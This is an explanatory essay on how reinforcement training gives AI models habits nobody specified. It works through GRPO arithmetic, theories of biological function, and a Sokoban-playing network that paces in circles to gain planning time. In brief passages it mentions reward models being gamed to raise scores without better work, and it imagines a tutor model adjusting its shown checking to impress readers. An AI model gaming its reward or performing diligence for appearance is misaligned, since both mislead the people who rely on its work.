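# What unplanned behaviours in reinforcement-trained AI models are for

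## How reinforcement training produces behaviour nobody specified

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it on the large language models behind their chatbots, partly to make them better at mathematics and programming. Because the method rewards results without specifying how to achieve them, models develop habits that no designer specified. It is often unclear whether a given habit helps the model perform or is only a by-product of training.

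By May 2026 hundreds of users had complained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, kept telling them to go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes examples from one person who got the advice for the third time in a night and another who got it at half past eight in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) likewise reports that the company considers the behaviour a quirk and not a built-in feature, but neither statement includes a cause.

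Some users guessed that Anthropic wanted to protect their health or save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, since Claude receives no information about how much a person has been using it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, pointed to the training data, which is full of people who sleep at night. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested either hidden instructions from the company or a way to end conversations that have nearly reached the limit of how much text the model can take in. The habit would serve a purpose if this last guess were right, but not if Liphardt's were. Nobody has shown that reinforcement training produced the habit, and judging whether it could have requires knowing what the training does to a model step by step.

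### From base model to reasoning model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions is called a policy. For a language model, the situation is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token.

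Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They usually then fine-tune it on worked examples that people have selected. In both stages, the model learns by imitating text. Reinforcement training instead scores the model's own attempts at a task, so it needs no text to imitate. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the score a program gives it is the reward. In mathematics, the program can be a verifier that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Where no program can check the quality of an answer, developers use a reward model, a second network that estimates which answers people would prefer.

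In zero-RL, developers apply reinforcement directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. They rewarded correct answers and a prescribed layout, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, which nobody had taught it to do. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning.

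That reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it answers. The term comes from a prompting technique: asking a model to think step by step often improves its answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to reason in a long chain of thought before replying. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that this text may be a plausible story composed after the fact rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. The chain of thought can also contain odd behaviour. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* relayed reports that o1 sometimes switched to Chinese or Persian on questions asked in English, which OpenAI had not explained at the time.

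### One update, worked through

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, is a good one to follow in detail, because DeepSeek published it and the arithmetic is short. The model first writes a group of answers to the same question: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each answer gets a reward r. The program then works out how far each answer stands above or below the rest of its group. This number is the answer's advantage:

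A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The program calculates the mean and standard deviation from the group's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The adjustment makes each token in an answer more probable at its position if the answer's advantage, A, is positive, and less probable if A is negative. The further A is from zero, the larger the change.

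GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, A. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from first principles for the case where the only reward comes at the end. The decisive reasoning step gets the same credit as the preamble and the filler, so GRPO favours good answers over bad ones without identifying which parts of an answer contributed to the result.

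If two answers in a group of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Averaging the squared deviations over all eight answers, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does, gives a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

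Now suppose that a phrase with no bearing on the mathematics, "let us tread carefully", occurs in one of the correct answers and in one of the wrong ones. Its net push is 1.73 − 0.58, about +1.15. The update makes the phrase more likely although it did nothing, and although it occurred as often in failure as in success. Correct answers were scarce in this group, so each of them weighs three times as much as a wrong one. (Adding up the weights like this is a simplification, since the effect of a push also depends on how probable the phrase already was in its place.)

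Useless phrases do not rise in general, however. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as Mishra and colleagues prove for the version without the division, and dividing them all by the same number changes nothing about that. If the phrase is equally likely to occur in any answer, correct or not, its expected push is that likelihood times the sum of the advantages, which is zero. The example shows how this comes about. There are 28 ways for a phrase to fall into two of eight answers:

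| Where the phrase occurs | Number of ways | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers | 1 | +3.46 |
| One correct, one wrong | 12 | +1.15 |
| Two wrong answers | 15 | −1.15 |

The pushes cancel exactly over all 28 cases, but each update uses only one case, and the phrase gains in 13 of the 28.

The accidental push gets smaller as the group grows. For a useless phrase that occurs in a quarter of the answers, the typical size of the push per occurrence (its standard deviation) is about 0.65 in a group of 8, 0.45 in a group of 16 and 0.22 in a group of 64. Groups in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, have advantages of zero and so produce no push. Averaging over many questions also reduces the push, and R1-Zero's training used 32 questions at each step. But the training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and each new rollout came from the most recently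 updated model. A phrase that has been reinforced by chance therefore starts the next round at a higher frequency, much as a useless gene variant can become common in a small population.

DeepSeek's version of GRPO penalises the model for drifting from a stored reference copy, which works against a phrase becoming more common by chance. For R1-Zero, the developers replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, and after each replacement the penalty no longer counted a phrase's earlier gains as drift. A phrase can therefore become established by luck, but the arithmetic doesn't show how much of any real model's phrasing arose this way.

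Reinforcement training does not require shared credit, either. *DeepSeekMath* tried a variant that scores each step of the reasoning, and *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists half a dozen later methods that use outside judges, learned weights or extra sampling to give different parts of an answer different credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes the general form, which adds to each token's A a term that is higher for steps that seem to have improved the chance of success. Such methods should reinforce idle phrases less, to the extent that they correctly estimate which steps helped.

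### Four ways for a behaviour to get there

The useless phrase illustrates one of four ways that reinforcement training can produce behaviour nobody specified. Several of them may contribute to a single habit.

1. The behaviour helped. It raised the chance of a correct answer, so the answers that contained it had higher advantages on average, and training made it more common. R1-Zero's checking of its own steps is a natural candidate. That checking and accuracy rose together during training is weak evidence for this, though, since anything that tends to occur in correct answers would rise too.

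2. The behaviour accompanied something that helped. Luck in small groups is one version of this. A standing association is a more powerful one. If "let us tread carefully" tends to introduce careful work, and so occurs in half of the correct answers but only a quarter of the wrong ones, its expected push in the example is about +0.87 per group. This push does not cancel over time. The phrase could be idle and still rise for as long as the association lasts.

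3. The scoring or the loss formula favoured it. (The loss formula is the expression that turns advantages into changes of the parameters.) A reward model may give higher scores for something its makers never had in mind, as when OpenAI found that one of its rewards favoured answers with goblins in them, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem*. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this weakness as the reason for using fixed rules on reasoning tasks: with a network as judge, long training tends to find ways of raising the score without better work.

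The loss formula can have a similar effect even with a perfect verifier. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, which *DAPO* (2025) notes may affect results. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so rambling in a wrong answer is penalised only lightly. The division also upsets the cancelling described above. Suppose the correct answers in the example are 500 tokens long, the wrong ones are 1,000, and a stock opening is equally likely in all eight. Together, the two correct answers then reinforce the opening twice as strongly as the six wrong ones discourage it.

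4. The model already had the behaviour from its data. *DeepSeek-R1* traces R1-Zero's mixing of languages to the base model, whose training text was largely English and Chinese. Reinforcement need not have created any such habit; it only had to leave it alone, and a reward for correct final answers gives no direct reason to stick to one language.

The routes are hard to tell apart by examining the finished model. A phrase may become more common during training because it improves answers, because it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons, or because the scoring overrates it, and the rise can look the same in all three cases. A habit inherited from the base model is easier to recognise, because one can sample that model's answers and count how often the habit appears.

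### Unplanned and new

Counting how often a behaviour occurs in the base model shows whether it is new. A behaviour is unplanned if the designers did not specify it in the instructions, the examples or the reward. A behaviour can have either property without the other. R1-Zero puts its reasoning between a pair of tags because DeepSeek asked for the tags in the prompt and rewarded their use. That steady habit may well have been new, but it was planned. The mixing of languages was unplanned but, on DeepSeek's account, already present in the base model. If an agent learns the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone, with no human games to copy, and starts walking in circles, that habit is both unplanned and new.

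A behaviour in a language model can only be new to a degree. GRPO trains on answers that the model itself has produced, so a behaviour has to occur in some rollout before it can be rewarded, and a base model trained on a large part of the internet will occasionally produce almost anything. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) set theirs for the word "wait" at 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. They found that zero-RL almost never pushed a model above it, but that some reinforcement recipes multiplied the word in models that had already learned it from their data. Reinforcement can therefore make an inherited behaviour more common, and finding the behaviour in the data does not explain why training had that effect.

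## Four meanings of "what a behaviour is for"

People who asked why Claude kept telling them to go to bed were asking several questions at once. One guess, that Anthropic wanted to protect users' health, is about what the designer intended. Another, that the advice ends overlong conversations, is about an effect. This second guess could mean that the habit formed in training because it had that effect, that the habit merely has that effect today, or that the model is trying to end the conversations. A made-up case shows that these questions can have different answers for the same habit.

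Suppose a company trains a model on arithmetic problems and rewards only correct final answers. The model develops a habit of solving every problem twice, and the second pass catches mistakes. The company then connects the model to a calculator, which makes no mistakes, and sells the model as a tutor. Students who see the second pass start to check their own work. Suppose researchers also find an internal representation of how careful the reader thinks the model is, and find that the model lengthens or drops the second pass depending on what will impress the reader.

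| Sense of "for" | Definition | What the second pass is for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | What the people who made the model meant the behaviour to do | Nothing, since nobody asked for it |
| Reinforced effect | The past effect that raised the behaviour's reward and so made training keep it | Catching slips |
| Causal role | What the behaviour contributes now to the performance of the system it belongs to | Teaching students to check |
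| Model's goal | An outcome that the model represents and adjusts its actions to bring about | Looking careful |

These answers don't contradict each other. Two engineers can both be right when one calls the second pass pointless because the calculator is never wrong and the other says it is there to catch slips.

### What the designers meant

A corkscrew is for drawing corks because people made it for that purpose. An unplanned behaviour, by definition, has no such purpose. But designers do intend the whole model to serve a purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether that purpose extends to parts nobody planned. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that it does not extend to them, because engineers have no beliefs about what the components of an opaque network do.

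The 2026 paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, and the plates contribute to that. On this view, forming the plates is therefore the minerals' function. The paper calls this a deployment function, which a component has if it contributes to whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do.

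The paper is about components, but the idea also applies to habits. The tutor's second pass has a deployment function because it helps to teach arithmetic. Bedtime advice at half past eight in the morning probably has none. This account combines the designer's intention with the causal role, since people's intentions determine which performance counts and present effects determine what contributes to it. A habit can therefore have a deployment function that the designers did not expect.

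### The effect that made training keep it

The idea of a reinforced effect comes from the philosophy of biology. In "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* describes this as a loop between causes and effects, in which an item's effects help explain why it exists. Hearts exist now because of what earlier hearts did, so the loop does not require causes to run backwards in time.

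Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the example of a leaking hose. A scientist notices the leak, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it knocked him out, yet nobody would say that knocking him out is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander rule out such cases by requiring a history of copying or selection. For Millikan (1984), an item with a proper function is a copy of earlier items whose effects helped cause the copying. In Neander's version (1991), as summarised in *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* (2018), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks and has not outlasted any rivals, so it has no function on either view.

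Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that copying is unnecessary. He starts from three tests that defenders of these theories already accept. A theory should separate functions, such as a nose's breathing, from lucky accidents, such as its holding up glasses. It should explain why a trait exists, as biologists mean to do when they say that zebra stripes deter biting flies. And it should allow for malfunction, since a broken arm still has a function that it can't perform. He argues that any process that keeps some items over their rivals because of what they do meets these tests. A trait's function is then whatever it did that led it to spread, or just last, better than the alternatives in a population.

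Trial and error is one such process. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever. Pulling the lever brings food, so the animal does it more often. Millikan counts the later pulls as copies of the earlier ones. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that one disposition has outlasted the others, which is enough for a function on his definition.

The words "in a population" prevent absurd results. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. According to Garson, this is because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's, whereas members of a population affect each other's chances. Neander then raised the case of rocks in a heap, which do affect each other because they grind each other down. Garson's answer draws on John Matthewson, who requires each member of a population to interact with many others, not only its neighbours. In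 *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends the population condition against later critics.

His main example of competition comes from kittens. If experimenters cover one eye from birth, most neurons in the visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. This does not happen if they cover both eyes, so disuse can't be the whole explanation. The open eye's connections must be displacing the other eye's.

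### Whether reinforcement training qualifies

Garson offers his definition for living things, not artefacts, so applying it to trained models extends it. Two of its conditions are easy to check: sampling produces variety, and the update favours what occurred in the better-scoring answers.

The population is harder to identify. The rollouts in a GRPO group affect one another. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one, but +1.00 if four are correct. The model's dispositions to continue in one way or another from a given point are a better candidate for the population, because they persist and rollouts do not. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when one gains, the rest together lose. A way of continuing can therefore become less likely without being penalised, because another has gained, much as the covered eye loses its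 connections. Each token's probability also depends on every other's, which seems to meet Matthewson's stricter requirement.

The mathematics of selection is similar too. Evolutionary game theory describes how a type spreads with the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here x is the type's share of the population, f is its payoff and f̄ is the average payoff. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a demonstration that a model of learning converges to this equation when time becomes continuous. The bracket has the same form as r − mean in GRPO. The paper also notes that neural network training differs in being strongly directed selection towards a set objective. That difference need not matter for functions, because a greyhound's long legs are for running fast even though breeders directed the selection.

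If this is right, reinforcement training can give behaviours functions, but not every behaviour it keeps has one. A phrase that became common by luck has no function, because nothing it did made training keep it. The same is true of a by-product, which only accompanied something that scored well. If the reward model favoured OpenAI's goblins for themselves, they do have a function, because their reinforced effect is a higher score from that model, however little they help a reader. Calling this a function does not praise it, since Garson says explicitly that the norms attached to functions have nothing to do with values.

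### What philosophers have made of language models

Philosophers have applied these theories to language models, mostly to ask whether a model's internal states represent anything. They use teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. For example, activity in a frog's brain represents flies if it helped the frog's ancestors reproduce by carrying information about flies.

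Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as artificial selection and take the function of a configuration of weights to be its part in reducing the training error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are less sure that training involves the right kind of selection, but point out that learning alone may be enough on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory. They also distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions such as stating facts. Reinforcement from human feedback can supply an ultimate function if it rewards true answers. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for representing the world, a history of selection and an appropriate causal and informational connection to the world.

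The main difficulty is identifying which effect the reward responded to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that ordinary next-token training does not penalise a false continuation for being false, whereas fine-tuning can. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards what people believe. A false answer that raters believe would get the same reward as a true one.

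Habits raise the same problem. If all the verifier's stored answers are correct, we can say equally well that working a sum twice raised the reward by getting the sum right or by matching the stored answer. The frog's case is just as unclear, since its ancestors would have done as well by detecting small dark moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way. The training history supports both descriptions of the habit unless the training data includes some wrong stored answers, which a correct sum would fail to match.

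Some critics reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, holds that only organisms, which encounter the world with concerns of their own, can ground meaning in it. Even if so, models' behaviours can still have reinforced effects, because these require only a history of reinforcement, not a representation.

### What the behaviour contributes now

Robert Cummins's "Functional Analysis" (1975) defines a part's function as whatever it does that helps explain an ability of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. The explanation breaks that ability down into simpler abilities of the parts. The heart's function, in an explanation of how blood circulates, is to pump.

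Functions are easy to find on this definition because each is relative to an account of some system. The heart's function is to thump, relative to an account of how doctors diagnose by ear. If Claude's bedtime advice makes some people log off, it has a function relative to an account of the load on Anthropic's servers, whatever anyone intended. Cummins limits this by saying that an analysis is only worth giving when it explains a complicated ability through much simpler ones. He does not say which abilities matter, though, so anyone who claims that a habit has a causal role needs to name the system and the performance being explained.

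A causal role does not provide a standard of correctness either. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* objects that, on this view, a part that stops making its usual contribution has not malfunctioned but only plays a different role. Deployment functions avoid this problem because people's purposes set the standard. The paper also argues that interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, mostly want to know how the parts serve present tasks, and that training history is largely irrelevant to them.

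That seems right for someone repairing a product. It is less convincing for someone who wants to predict what another month of training will do, since this depends on which effects the scoring rewards. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson rejects assigning one theory of function to each discipline and recommends using several within each. AI research is a good candidate for this, since the same team may need both to explain a habit and to decide whether to keep it.

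### What the model represents

A behaviour can have a reinforced effect that the model does not represent. Suppose an agent gets a reward for leaving a maze, and the exits in its training mazes are always on the right. It may learn to turn right at every junction. Reaching the exit is the reinforced effect of turning right, but the agent need not represent any exit. If someone moved the exit to the left and let the agent see it, an agent with the goal of leaving would change its route, while one with only the habit would keep turning right. Reward can explain why a behaviour exists without being the model's goal.

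A model's goals may also be hard to state. In a later summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could lead it to represent features of the world that match no human concept. A description such as "looking careful" might then fit most of the model's behaviour but still misstate its goal.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists avoid such confusions by separating four questions about any behaviour, which Niko Tinbergen set out in "On Aims and Methods of Ethology" (1963): what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what it does for survival. Black-headed gulls, for example, carry broken eggshells away from their nests. Tinbergen's group laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and crows found more of the eggs that had shells nearby. The experiment explains how the habit helps eggs survive,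 but not what makes a gull pick up a shell.

In a language model, a habit's mechanism is the internal computations that produce it. Its development covers when it appeared during training and which updates strengthened it. Its history goes back further, to the people who wrote the training text and to any earlier models whose output became training data. Its present use is the causal role it plays now.

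The analogy is imperfect because natural selection acts over an animal's evolutionary history, whereas reinforcement happens during the model's own training. A reinforced effect therefore belongs under development, like a learned habit of pulling a lever. A model's goal belongs under mechanism. The scheme has no place for the designer's intention because it was made for animals such as gulls, which have no designers.

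The scheme also shows that some rival explanations can be compatible. For example, Liphardt's and Derikiants's guesses about Claude's bedtime advice could both be right, since the advice could have come from human writing and now serve to close long conversations. The two guesses conflict only if one of them is the complete explanation.

### Three hard cases

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and by chance turns a dead tree into his exact physical double, the Swampman. Similarly, a file of random numbers could happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. A network with those weights would work every sum twice, as the trained model does. On Cummins's account, the habit has the same function in both networks. On a selected-effects theory, it has no function in the random one, because no past effect helped to put it there.

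That verdict is easier to accept than it first seems, because the random file contains the habit only by chance. The consequence for goals is more troubling. If representation requires a history of selection, the random file represents nothing and so has no goals, even though it would adjust its behaviour to every reader just as the trained model does. *Making AI Intelligible* says that denying content to such a creature is arguably a bad result, and anyone who had to predict the file's behaviour would have good reason to ignore the denial.

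*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) compares language models with the Swampman because they too lack an evolutionary past. It then turns to Shea's theory, on which functions can also come from learning and design. On this theory, trained models can have functions, but the random file can't, at least until it is trained itself. Ordinary copies of a trained model are not Swampmen, because their weights were copied from the model rather than matching it by chance.

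Copying is more complicated when a model copies only behaviour. Developers often train a small student model to imitate the answers of a larger teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1. Suppose the teacher does each sum twice because checking raised its reward in training, and the student picks up the habit without receiving any reward. On Millikan's theory, the habit's function can pass to the student, because the student copied the habit from the teacher, and the teacher had it because checking caught mistakes. The student's second calculation would then be for catching mistakes even if the student were too weak to catch any.

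Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitating another without anything like selection, which suggests that the student's habit has no function of its own. But imitation training also makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. If that counts as selection, the selected effect was matching the teacher's text, and every habit the student copied, including the harmful ones, would have that function. It is simpler to call the second pass an inherited behaviour, meaning one that the student had before any reinforcement began. It has no reinforced effect in the student, and the teacher's history can't show that it helps the student.

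The third case is a habit that has lost its use. Suppose the company puts the model with the calculator into a program that reads only the final answer. The second pass now catches no slips and teaches nobody, so it has no useful causal role. Its reinforced effect is still catching slips, because that depends on its training history. It sounds odd to say the habit is "for" something it can no longer do, but biologists say much the same of organs that have lost their use.

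The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that some theorists separate a trait's first spread from its later maintenance. One definition quoted in *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* counts as functions only the effects that explain a trait's recent maintenance. This definition works well for animals, because selection continues in every generation. A finished model receives no further updates, so its most recent selection is whatever happened at the end of training, even if people use the model for years. If the company resumed training with the calculator attached, the second pass would stop affecting the reward and could then persist for a long time without any recent function, unless the company also penalised long answers.

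## How to show that a behaviour does useful work

The arithmetic tutor is made up, so its second pass does whatever the example requires, but finding out what a real model's behaviour does takes experiments. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments, reported in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, on a small network that sometimes walks in a circle before it gets on with a puzzle. They argue that the circles give it time to work out a plan. The case is unusually instructive because they could replay thousands of puzzles, read and edit the network's internal state, and retrain it under different rules.

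### The puzzle and the player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this study have four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 squares inside the outer wall. The network received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. It learned from these rewards alone, over about two billion steps.

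The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a hidden state (a set of numbers that serves as its memory) from one step to the next. At each step it runs its three layers three times and then picks a move. The hidden state lets the network keep working on the same position if the board stays the same for a few steps.

Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced this design in 2019, found that the agent plays better after being made to stand still at the start of a level. Each step it spends standing still is called a thinking step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that with six thinking steps the agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels, gaining 6.9% that it had failed without them and losing 2.2% that it had solved. The extra time mainly keeps the agent from acting too soon. On the levels that it solved only with the six steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four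 steps too early.

Left to itself, the agent sometimes leaves a square and comes back to it without touching a box. These circles leave the board unchanged, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. But they may do the same job as thinking steps, by giving the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

### Reading the plan with a probe

Testing this idea requires a way to see the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained it on recorded games, where the answer is known, to predict for each square of the grid which direction a box will next move off it, if one ever does. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the hidden state must contain the information in an easily readable form.

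They scored the probe by its F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted pushes that happen) and recall R (the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the probe predicts ten pushes and the agent makes twelve, including six of those predicted, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55. The score compares the plan with what the agent goes on to do, not with the best solution, so a bad plan can score highly if the agent sticks to it. A low F1 means that the plan is still unsettled.

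A probe can also read out information that the network never uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by changing the hidden state just enough for the probe to read a different direction, then checking whether the agent's move changed to match. Edits based on the box probe changed the agent's move as intended 82.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a similar probe for the agent's own path. The network's moves therefore depend on its plan for the boxes, and the box probe reads that plan reasonably well.

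*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a separately trained agent of the same design. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's plan towards the long one. When the choice concerned the agent's own route, the agent took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect in only about 30% of cases. The plan also became more accurate over five thinking steps, and the agent's ability to benefit from such steps emerged during training together with the plan.

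*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains why more time helps. The network extends its plan by a few squares at each pass, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so a long detour takes more passes than a short path. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it, so an alternative can replace it.

### What a circle has to earn

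A circle of four steps carries a penalty of 0.4. If finishing brings a reward of 10 and nothing else changes, the circle increases the expected total reward when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 0.4 / 10, or four percentage points. This calculation leaves out the time limit and the discounting of later rewards, both of which affect the result.

Suppose that a solution takes 30 steps, the median on the easier levels used for training, and that a failed attempt runs until a time limit of 120 steps. Finishing is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, and failing costs 12. The circle reduces the value of finishing to 6.6 but leaves the cost of failing unchanged, because a failed attempt lasts 120 steps either way. If p is the chance of finishing without the circle and q the chance with it, the circle pays when

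6.6q − 12(1 − q) > 7p − 12(1 − p)

or 18.6q > 19p. An agent with an even chance of finishing would need to gain only about one percentage point.

In training, each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 3%, so a four-step circle reduces the value of everything that comes later by about 11%. With discounted rewards, the same calculation gives q > 1.13p. The rewards for single boxes raise the requirement further, since the circle delays those too.

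| What the calculation includes | Chance of finishing needed with the circle, if it is 50% without |
|---|---|
| Finishing bonus and cost of the circle only | 54% |
| Also the steps up to the solution or the time limit | 51% |
| Also discounting | 57% |
| Also box rewards, if the agent places three boxes at even intervals whether or not it finishes | 61% |

The calculation assumes that the circle doesn't change the length of the solution and never pushes it past the time limit. The limit varied between 91 and 120 steps during training, but the variation hardly affects the discounted results.

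Six thinking steps helped the network solve only an extra 4.7% of levels on average, so circling on every level would probably lose reward. Circling can increase reward if the network does it mainly where its plan is poor. Few training levels offered that opportunity late in training, since the finished network solves 99.3% of levels of that kind. Any pressure to keep circling must have come from the rare hard levels or from earlier in training, when the network failed more often.

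### The evidence that circles buy time

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on levels of medium difficulty, counting overlapping circles as one. Most began within the first five steps, when the plan has had the least time to form. This fits the hypothesis, but a network with an unfinished plan might do many odd things early on.

They then compared the plan at the start of a circle with the plan at the same step of other games in which the agent was not circling. On hard levels, the plan's F1 was 51% at the start of circles and 68% in the other games. It rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 otherwise. The plan also grew faster during circles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 otherwise.

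The gap in F1 at the start is the more informative result, because it shows that circles tend to occur when the plan is unsettled. The faster improvement may only mean that a poor plan has more room to improve. Because the network does the same amount of computation at every step, the hypothesis requires only that the plan improves while the boxes stay where they are, not that it improves faster during a circle.

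If the agent circles because it needs more time to think, giving it that time should make the circles disappear. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. In a more exact test, when the agent was about to begin a circle of N steps, the researchers made it stand still for N steps instead. A circle leaves the board unchanged, so the game reaches the same position after N steps either way. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution, on the same path it took after circling.

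Standing still did not fully replace circling. After a real circle, the agent went the next N steps without starting another in 98.8% of cases, compared with 82.4% after standing still. The circles that followed standing still may have been accidental, or the agent may have needed still more time. The original network also had no "do nothing" action, so standing still may have affected it in ways that walking did not.

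*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the circles' disappearance that the network does use them to form a plan. This conclusion is too strong, for two reasons.

The unchanged path shows that circling does nothing that standing still would not do, but both could be useless. The evidence that the extra time helps is a separate finding that thinking steps let the agent solve more levels, and that finding is an average over all levels, not only those with circles. None of the experiments above runs the direct test, which would force the agent to move on whenever it was about to circle, give it no time in exchange, and check whether it failed more often.

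The circles could also be a symptom of an unfinished plan. The agent might set off on one route, change its plan and turn back. It did something like this on a specially built level with two equally good routes, where it took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. Such circles would also occur early, when the plan is poor, and disappear if the agent had time to settle its plan before moving. They might still give the agent useful time to plan, and so have a causal role, but training need not have kept them for that reason.

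### Making it cheaper to wait

Retraining the network with different penalties helps to distinguish these explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the network that could choose to do nothing. The penalty for moving was still 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version. If stalling were worthless, training should have discouraged waiting even when its penalty was smaller, since each wait is penalised and delays every later reward.

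The networks waited more when waiting was penalised less. The total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed about the same or fell slightly, so waiting seems to have replaced much of the circling. This is the best evidence that training reinforced circling for the delay it produces, because it shows what training does when the networks can delay at a different penalty. Some circles remained even when waiting carried the smaller penalty, and these could be accidents.

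The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% as the penalty for taking time shrank over the same range. The researchers describe performance as similar, but it should have held steady or improved if the only change had been a smaller penalty for waiting. The smaller penalty must have affected something else in training, and a weaker player may stall for different reasons, so the experiment isolates the penalty's effect on stalling less cleanly than it first appears.

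The researchers excluded any stalling after the agent placed its last box in a level. Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent often walks in circles until time runs out. Those circles look like the early ones, but the agent has no plan left to improve. The same behaviour can therefore do useful work at one point in a game and none at another.

### A network without memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which carries no hidden state between steps and computes everything afresh from the current board, so moving in circles can't give it more thinking time. They state that it almost never circles and, in an appendix, that it cannot, but they infer this from its design rather than from a count of circles.

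A ResNet can walk in a circle, but if it always makes the same move on the same board, it will repeat the circle until time runs out, so training would strongly discourage the habit. A circle lowers the recurrent network's score by only a few tenths of a point, so training might have left the habit in place even if it were useless. Finding no circles in the ResNet would therefore not settle whether the recurrent network's circles are useful. Finding frequent circles would be more informative, because it would show that they can arise without any benefit from extra time.

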